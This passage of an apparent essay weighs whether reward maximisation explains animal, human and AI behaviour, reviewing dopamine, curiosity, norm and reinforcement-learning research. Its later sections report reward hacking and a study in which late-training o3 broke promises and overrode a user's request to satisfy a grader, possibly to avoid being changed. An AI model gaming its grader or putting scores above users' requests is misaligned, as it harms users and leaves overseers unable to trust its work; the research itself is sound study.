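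Rats don't always make this adjustment. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a forum post that applies Byrnes's theory of the brain, compares the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they didn't favour the lever unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty.

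The post suggests that timing partly explains the difference. The salt had always arrived within seconds of the lever, whereas the other rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. On Byrnes's theory, innate circuits treat salt as good for an animal that lacks it, but they only receive forecasts of what is about to happen. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but often didn't open the flap to reach the food. Being full seems to have lowered the value they placed on the food more than the value they placed on the lever, which is hard to reconcile with a single, up-to-date measure of reward guiding every step.

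### Wanting and liking

People usually want what they like, but the brain seems to produce wanting and liking separately. Researchers measure liking in rats by their faces, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter or very salty tastes. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviewed the evidence and reported new tests on rats that had lost almost all their dopamine. These rats would starve without help, yet their faces showed they still enjoyed sugar. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor learning about reward. They think it makes rewards and their cues attractive, an effect they call incentive salience, or "wanting".

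In the salt experiment, over 80 per cent of the rats also made pleased faces at the lever, so it isn't a clear case of wanting without liking. A 2020 experiment by Shelley Warlow and colleagues comes closer. When rats touched a rod that gave them an electric shock, the researchers stimulated the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain. The rats went back to the rod again and again, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although ordinary learning from punishment should have kept them away. People with addictions sometimes describe a similar craving for a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

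If reward means pleasure, these animals don't maximise it. A defender can reply that reward is whatever signal strengthens behaviour, and that stimulating the amygdala supplied that signal artificially. This is reasonable, and Sutton and Haas's example of the athlete already showed that reward and pleasure differ. But a defender who says this can no longer cite people's enjoyment of something as evidence that it is rewarding.

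### One scale for everything?

People can choose between things as different as a holiday and a new roof, which would be easier if the brain measured the value of everything on one scale. Sepulveda Delgado's *From decisions to aesthetic values in cognitive neuroscience* illustrates this idea of a "common currency" by comparing the Mona Lisa, the International Space Station and a banana.

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. If a monkey was equally happy with one drop of its favourite juice or three drops of another, some neurons fired about equally for both offers. Their firing seemed to reflect how much the monkey valued the juice, whichever juice it was.

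In a 2015 experiment by Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin, monkeys gave up some water to learn early how a gamble had turned out, although knowing didn't change the result. Their choices showed that they traded water against information, but neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tended to register the two separately, with no sign of adding them up.

The brain may add up these separate signals elsewhere. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, describe the orbitofrontal cortex as "a value-making neural network". In a network that calculates a total, many cells would carry only parts of the sum, so separate signals don't rule out a common currency, though they make it harder to prove that one exists.

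Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain often needs to calculate values. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car will take the orange, and someone who has to get to work will take the car, without deciding how much either is worth. Juechems and Summerfield also think that the most pressing need often determines the choice. A person's priorities would then depend on their situation, but an observer might still be able to describe them with one number that changes with the person's needs. Evidence of trade-offs is therefore better support for the weak claim that people act as if they maximised such a number than for the strong claim that their brains compute it.

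### What do dopamine neurons report?

If a single reward trains the brain, dopamine neurons should all send out the same prediction error. The classic recordings from monkeys suggested that most of them do. Engelhard later recorded dopamine neurons in mice as they navigated and made decisions in a virtual maze, and found that different neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position or what it saw.

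Daw, Engelhard and others have since proposed that each neuron signals the part of the error that comes from one feature of the situation. Suppose a mouse expects 5 units of reward because of a pattern on the left wall and another 3 because it is near the end of the maze. If the pattern disappears, the neuron for the pattern signals a fall of 5, while the neuron for position signals no change. The parts add up to the ordinary prediction error, so the neurons can differ even if the mouse is learning about only one reward. Consistent with this model, *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) describes dopamine signals for particular visual features.

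Other dopamine responses are harder to explain as parts of a single total reward. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024) discusses evidence that dopamine neurons in rats and people respond when one reward replaces another that is equally good. A learner that tracked only the amount of reward would register no error. The signal would help an animal that needs to know which reward it will get as well as how good it will be, as the rats did when they ran short of salt.

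Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, make a more radical challenge. They think that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to find its cause. Suppose a bell rings before every meal, but only one ring in ten leads to a meal. Looking forward, the bell is a poor predictor, at 10 per cent. Looking back, it came before 100 per cent of meals. An animal that remembers the second figure can work out the first:

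P(meal after bell) = P(bell before meal) × P(meal) / P(bell)

To test this, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random, about 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, the first drops should have caused the largest response, because the mice had never had sugar water and didn't expect it. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, although the mice had drunk eagerly from the start. In another test, the mice learned that a sound meant sugar water 3 seconds later, and the researchers then increased the delay to 9 seconds. The dopamine response to the sound should have shrunk, because a reward is worth less when it comes later, but it didn't change significantly.

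Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odour led to water 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then added water at other times. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response to that odour fell. When a second odour came before the extra water, licking after the original odour didn't decrease and the dopamine response to it fell much less. The causal model failed to predict this difference. Temporal-difference learning can explain it if the mice also learn a value for the time between odours. Unannounced water makes that time more valuable, so the original odour brings a smaller increase in value.

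Two studies published in 2026 favour the causal model. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a sound followed by sugar water. One group got this pairing about once a minute, and the other about once every ten minutes. The first group took 94 pairings on average to learn the connection and the second took fewer than 9, so both needed about the same total time. Standard models assume that an animal learns more when it gets more pairings. If a mouse instead learns by looking back from each reward, as in the causal model, it should learn more from each reward when rewards are rare.

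*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested how mice forget. If a sound stops leading to sugar water, mice stop responding to it but quickly start again when the reward returns. The causal model implies that they still remember that the sound came before rewards, and that they forget this only when they get rewards without the sound. More than two days after some mice had stopped responding to the first sound, the researchers gave them rewards after a different one. These mice relearned the first sound slowly, as if the memory had gone. Several models based on reward errors did not predict this, including one that learns the structure of the task with a neural network.

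The dispute isn't settled. *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) concedes that the original theory is "probably too simple" but argues that a broader version can explain much of what seems to contradict it. Even if the causal model is right, mice may still be maximising reward, since knowing what causes a reward helps them get more of it. But the dopamine recordings would then no longer be direct evidence that brains learn as temporal-difference programs do.

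### Paying to satisfy curiosity

Curiosity leads people to do crosswords and stay up late to finish murder mysteries. In a 2020 experiment by Johnny Lau and colleagues, people watched magic tricks and decided whether to risk an electric shock to find out how the tricks worked. The more curious they were, the more willing they were to take the risk. Hungry participants made similar decisions about food. The striatum, which responds to many kinds of reward, was more active when people accepted either kind of gamble. Curiosity therefore seems to compete with pain and hunger as a reward would.

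But calling curiosity a reward doesn't explain where it comes from. In a 2024 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach criticise psychologists who explain behaviour by motives such as curiosity or a need for competence. If the only evidence of the motive is the behaviour, the motive is a black box that names the behaviour without explaining it. They want theories to describe the mental steps that produce the behaviour. For example, a girl notices that she doesn't know why the moon changes shape, looks it up, and finds the answer rewarding. This makes her more likely to look things up in future, and the answer raises new questions. Over time she becomes what we call a curious person, but her curiosity is this whole pattern, not a separate cause of it.

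Many other researchers replied in the journal. Some defended broad motives as useful explanations, and some argued that evolutionary theory can show what a motive is for and so limit which motives psychologists may propose. Murayama and Jach's criticism also applies to reward. Their own account of curiosity uses reward, but it specifies what triggers the reward and what the person learns from it, so researchers can test each step.

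### Punishing cheats and keeping promises

In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which groups of four students could put money into a common project. For each unit someone put in, each of the four members got 0.4, so the group gained 0.6 but the contributor lost 0.6. Students could then pay 1 unit to take 3 units from another member. They were never grouped with the same people again, so they couldn't profit if someone they punished contributed more later. Even so, 84 per cent punished someone at least once, and they mostly punished members who had contributed little.

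The punishers weren't maximising their money. They might have been maximising a reward that included the satisfaction of revenge, but an economist could make up a similar satisfaction to explain any choice. Dominique de Quervain and colleagues (2004) found some independent evidence that revenge is rewarding. They scanned men's brains while the men decided whether to punish a partner who had betrayed their trust. The dorsal striatum was active when they could punish effectively, and those with more activity there when punishment was free also spent more when they had to pay for it. The study was small, and activity in this area doesn't always mean reward, but it predicted choices that the researchers hadn't used to identify the reward.

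Norms are a harder case. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If it upsets you to know that someone is being tortured, you may help out of sympathy, partly to relieve your own distress. You might also help out of commitment, because you think torture is wrong, even if it doesn't upset you and helping leaves you worse off. Sen thought that because of such commitments, what people choose can differ from what is good for them.

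Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) asked people to walk a figure across a screen past several red traffic lights. They told participants to wait for green, but waiting cost money and there was no penalty for crossing on red. Many people waited anyway. The researchers explain this by subtracting how bad a person feels about breaking rules from the money she earns. If waiting costs her $1 and breaking the rule feels as bad as losing $2, she is better off waiting.

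This treats commitment as one more term in the reward, but we can't tell whether that is right from her behaviour at traffic lights alone. If following the rule is worth 2 dollars to her, she should cross once waiting costs more than that. If no sum would make her cross, the rule is a strict priority, which a single number can't express. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because a researcher can't offer unlimited money, and someone with a very high price may refuse every offer the researcher can make.

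Experiments can still distinguish between explanations of why people keep commitments. Someone may keep a promise to avoid disappointing the other person, or because she gave her word. In 2008 Christoph Vanberg let people exchange promises and then secretly gave some of them new partners, who had received similar promises from somebody else. The old and new partners had similar expectations, but people were more likely to be generous to a partner they had made a promise to. Their reward, if they had one, must have depended on whether they had made the promise as well as on how anyone would feel.

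### Finding a reward after the fact

For any behaviour, one can find a reward that it maximises. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviours equally good, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even if we rule out such empty rewards, behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. A man who carries an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and be good at it, or may want to get wet and be very bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to identify the right one. People readily choose the first explanation because they already know a lot about other people and umbrellas.

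Reward maximisation therefore can't be tested if a defender may choose the reward after seeing the behaviour and let it depend on anything, but it can be tested if the defender first says what the reward can depend on. Suppose a woman buys tea for 3 dollars when she could have had cake for 2, and the next day buys cake for 3 when she could have had tea for 2. Tea must have been worth at least a dollar more to her than cake on the first day, and at least a dollar less on the second. No fixed reward for tea, cake and money can explain both choices. A defender might say she was tired of tea, but an experimenter can check this by offering both choices many times in random order.

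James Andreoni and John Miller used a more general test of this kind in 2002. They asked students to divide tokens between themselves and another person, and varied how much each token was worth to each of them. Only about a quarter of the students were purely selfish, but more than 98 per cent made choices consistent with maximising a single quantity. So generosity isn't evidence against maximisation. But this consistency doesn't prove that the students' brains computed that quantity, since someone who followed a simple rule, such as always splitting the money equally, would also pass the test.

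### Evidence that would count against it

If a diner reliably preferred soup to salad, salad to fish and fish to soup, these circular preferences would be evidence against a single reward. Amos Tversky reported such circles in 1969 among people choosing between gambles. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that most results of this kind fit people who always have a consistent ranking but sometimes change it. To rule out such changes, a researcher would need to show that the circle persists while the person's needs, mood and knowledge stay the same.

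A failed prediction would be stronger evidence, because it would also test whether the brain itself uses reward. Researchers could measure a person's bodily needs and brain responses in one set of situations, use them to estimate the reward, and then predict the person's choices in new situations. If people regularly chose the option with less of that reward, knew what they were giving up, and didn't change with practice, the estimate would be wrong. If every estimate fixed in advance failed in this way, while a theory of rules or separate needs predicted the same choices correctly, researchers could reasonably conclude that people don't maximise a single reward.

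De Quervain's scans and Keramati and Gutkin's formula are small steps towards such a test. Each offers a way to identify a reward without relying on the choice that the reward is supposed to explain, but only for one kind of choice. Nobody has yet measured a single reward that predicts when the same person will eat, solve a puzzle, punish a cheat and keep a promise.

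## What AI systems show about reward and its limits

Researchers have to infer the reward in people and animals, but they can look it up for an AI system because engineers chose it. They can therefore use AI to test both parts of the critics' reply, that reward is necessary and that it isn't sufficient.

### How engineers make a leading model

Engineers train leading language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. This is self-supervised learning and involves no reward. From the text, the model learns grammar, facts, many styles of writing and many of the ways people solve problems. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions.

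*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a middle stage of training in which the model learns from high-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. In the last stage, the model attempts tasks and receives reward. Software can check the result if the task is a sum or a computer program. For something like a letter of advice, engineers usually train a second network to predict which answers a judge would prefer, and use its score as the reward.

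Lambert estimates that there are about a million training environments, and says that reinforcement learning now takes more computing power on balance than pretraining. For a model called Beam, engineers ran 6,144 chips for just under four weeks of pretraining, then about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Much of the computing power in the second stage goes into generating attempts, so the larger number of chips doesn't mean that Beam learned more from reward than from text.

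### A model trained by reward straight after pretraining

The Chinese company DeepSeek left out the middle stage when it made R1-Zero, so this model gives an unusually clear view of what reward adds. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

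A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model also began to write longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded none of this directly. Silver and colleagues predicted this kind of result.

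But R1-Zero had a great deal of human knowledge before it received any reward. DeepSeek had pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this pretraining is why the base model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to improve.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, R1, from the same base in several steps. R1's scores show roughly what each kind of training contributed.

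| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Pleasing a judge (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after reward for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after more examples, including writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after reward for reasoning and for judged answers | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

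Rewarding models for answers that could be checked mainly improved their mathematics. Training on examples and rewarding answers that a judge scored well did more to improve how well models followed instructions and how highly a judge rated their answers. DeepSeek used judged rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers.

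### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Before training with reward, R1-Zero's base model already got about one in six AIME answers right. The training may have given the model new mathematical ability, or it may only have made the model more reliable at using the ability it had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A made-up example with two problems shows how training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt but lower it when it gets many.

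| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| After reward training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. The researchers also read the successful answers to 25 problems that one base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, so the base models weren't just guessing. They concluded that current reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways to reason.

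Even if they are right, reward made an important difference because it clearly improved reliability, which is part of ability. A student who gets one answer in fifty right, and can't tell which one, can't do mathematics in the ordinary sense.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which one model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. The student model learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't, although it received no reward during this training. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had learned partly from reward. The result therefore shows that a learner can acquire by imitation abilities that reward helped to produce in another, but not that those abilities could have developed without any reward.

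Critics questioned how Yue and colleagues counted successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and argues that reward improves reasoning by this measure. This is plausible because good reasoning usually leads to correct answers. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for its answers may write reasoning that doesn't support its answer or has little influence on it.

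Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a small model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different points in its pretraining. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs did not improve. It also increased the number of problems the model could solve when given 32 attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported appeared only if the model had first learned from worked solutions.

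This can't be the whole explanation, because in their mathematics tests Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The difference may arise because those base models had already learned from worked solutions during pretraining. Lambert doubts that any base model with little exposure to step-by-step reasoning still exists. The number of attempts also matters, since Yue and colleagues often saw the base model overtake its trained version only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

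Reward training can greatly improve a model's accuracy by changing only a few of its choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write its own answers but replaced any token that differed from the reward-trained version's first choice. They replaced about 4 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. The base model evidently had most of the skills it needed but chose poorly at a few important points.

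### Putting skills together

A model might be able to do every step of a solution but never put the steps together. If each of ten steps succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 0.6 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 95 per cent raises the chain to 60 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward creates new abilities by improving small skills until long solutions become possible. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reward could build complex reasoning once a model had the component skills.

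Other experiments were less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reward usually failed when a problem required both, and they solved almost no problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reward helped a model combine skills in longer chains only if the model had already seen some short combinations.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The second adds 3 to the leading digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. The models did each operation almost perfectly on its own but solved none of the test problems that combined them.

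Reward then had no effect on two of the models but raised the third's score from 0 to 48 per cent. Qu found that the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began, so it had some successes for reward to strengthen. After Qu also showed the models 100 examples of combined operations, one of the two that reward hadn't helped solved 6 per cent of test problems at the first attempt, and reward raised this to 45 per cent. The share it could solve in 64 attempts also rose, from 18 to 48 per cent, so reward had done more than make the model repeat its old successes.

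These are toy problems, but they show why Roitblat was partly right that reward can only select among options that already exist. If a model never succeeds, reward has nothing to select. But once it succeeds occasionally, each improvement can make harder problems solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this idea to argue that well-chosen sequences of problems can train a model to do things its base model could not. A person or the world still has to provide the sequence.

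### What models can do in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In March 2025, the best public models succeeded half the time on software tasks of about an hour. By November 2026, that task length was as high as 27 hours on new, harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

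AI has also proved things that no mathematician had proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted it in November. That same month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous questions about prime numbers.

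No model could have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. They therefore go beyond imitation in the sense Silver and Sutton meant when they argued that imitating people would not be enough for superhuman ability. But the leading models learn from both text and reward, so we can't tell from the proofs alone how much each contributed.

Progress has been slower on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up in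 the same way.

A defender of reward can argue that models lack judgement because nobody has found a good way to reward it, not because they need another kind of component. Engineers can reward a correct proof as soon as software has checked it, but they may have to wait years to learn whether a research direction was good. Another possible explanation is that text contains less evidence of good judgement for a model to learn from. Better rewards for judgement would help to show which explanation is right.

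### Ability without pain or emotion by design

Engineers built neither a pain system nor emotion regulation into these models, yet the models can prove theorems and work for hours on software. This is strong evidence that these abilities don't require either component as a separate part.

Language models are weaker evidence that intelligence could develop without pain or emotion anywhere in its history, because they learned from people who have both. A model can give sensible advice about hot stoves because people burned themselves and wrote about it. A language model also has no body to injure, unlike the children in Pakistan who couldn't feel pain, and engineers can restart a failed training run, so it never has to survive its own mistakes as an animal does.

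The models also learn from something like punishment. In R1-Zero's training, a wrong answer had a reward of 0, but its advantage was negative when compared with a correct answer, so training made it less likely. Claude's emotion patterns, which nobody designed, are a further complication.

The models' success shows that a learner can acquire much of what others learned through pain and emotion, but an animal, or an agent learning alone in a dangerous world, may still need pain.

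### Reward without human examples

A system that became broadly capable through reward alone would be a stricter test of the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Game-playing programs come closest. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned without them. Plaat says programs like these show how "one kind of intelligence" works, the kind needed for two-player strategy games.

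DeepMind has also trained agents in more varied worlds. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), it rewarded agents for success in hundreds of thousands of games, such as hide and seek, across thousands of simulated landscapes. The agents could then play many new games without further training, and sometimes experimented with objects until something worked. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer, a program that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without watching people play. Dreamer used reward to choose its actions, but learned much of its world model by predicting what it would observe.

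These agents are impressive in their own worlds, but they can't explain a proof or comfort a friend. Silver and colleagues can fairly reply that nothing in those worlds rewarded such abilities, but then the agents' successes don't confirm the larger claim either. The most broadly capable models of 2026 started from human text. Silver's new company hopes to do without it, and Kahn reports that three of its recent recruits worked on AlphaStar. That program began by imitating human players and went on to reach the highest level of the strategy game StarCraft II.

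The comparison suggests that human data can replace much exploration. A game-playing agent can learn from millions of bad games because each one takes very little computation. An agent that had to invent language before it could ask a question would have no successes to reward, which is the problem that stopped Qu's models. People needed many generations to develop language and mathematics, which each child now learns from others. A language model is more like a child than AlphaZero is in that respect, although it gets far more text than any child could read.

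### Do models trained by reward seek reward?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward need not become a model's goal. Suppose a robot gets reward for putting away rubbish, and could also get it by pressing a hidden button. If the robot never presses the button during training, reward never strengthens the tendency to press it. If the robot later learns about the button, it may avoid pressing it, because the reward would train it to press the button and neglect the rubbish. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, rather than to pursue the coin or the reward.

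It is hard to tell whether a language model pursues doing a task well or getting a high score, because both usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the process that scores its answers, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a programming task.

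| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's choices depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. It showed a similar tendency in trivial choices of programming style, which suggests that dishonesty alone doesn't explain it. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, without mentioning a grader, the model's choices changed much less during training. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model had information that a grader would reward an even one. It dismissed the user's request in its reasoning and chose an even number.

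These results show that reward training can produce models that seek reward, at least in some situations, but they don't refute Turner's claim that it doesn't have to. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it can't establish how common reward-seeking is, but it is a reason not to generalise from o3.

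Højmark and colleagues also can't say whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake. A model might instead please its grader to avoid being changed. Turner's stronger prediction, that trained agents will not value reward above everything else, therefore remains open, but relying on it when training a new model would be unwise.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks will favour strategies that work everywhere. For example, checking units earns reward in physics problems but not in poetry, while working out what the grader wants can earn reward in both. If the framework is right, the variety that makes a model more general could also make it more likely to seek reward. Turner's argument would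 then apply better to agents with narrow training than to the leading models.

Whether a trained model wants a high score or just likes solving problems matters more for safety than for Silver and colleagues' claim that reward is enough. Their claim only requires reward to produce ability, which it can do in either case. But a model that mainly wants to please its grader has less reason to do good work when no one is grading it.

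### What is still missing

Language models still lack the continual learning that Sutton wants, apart from what they can keep in a conversation or in notes. People, by contrast, get better at a new job by doing it, without separate retraining. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimated that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, though the figure is only an impression.

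Continual learning is difficult for neural networks because new training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says the ideas behind continual backprop can cure it completely. He wants to build a mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, but so far this is only a plan. Even if it works, it will improve how the agent learns, and reward will still be the agent's goal.

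Models also lack many human behaviours. They can write about hunger, homesickness and grief, but they don't look for food or take time off work to mourn.

Adding the components that critics propose has so far had modest results. A separate system for learning from punishment made a simulated robot safer in a maze, and an emotion module had more effect on a chatbot's way of talking than on its decisions. Neither experiment gave a leading model the judgement to choose a research direction or the ability to learn on the job. A convincing test would add one of these components to such a model, keep its training text and rewards the same, and check whether the model could do something that more training alone had not taught it.
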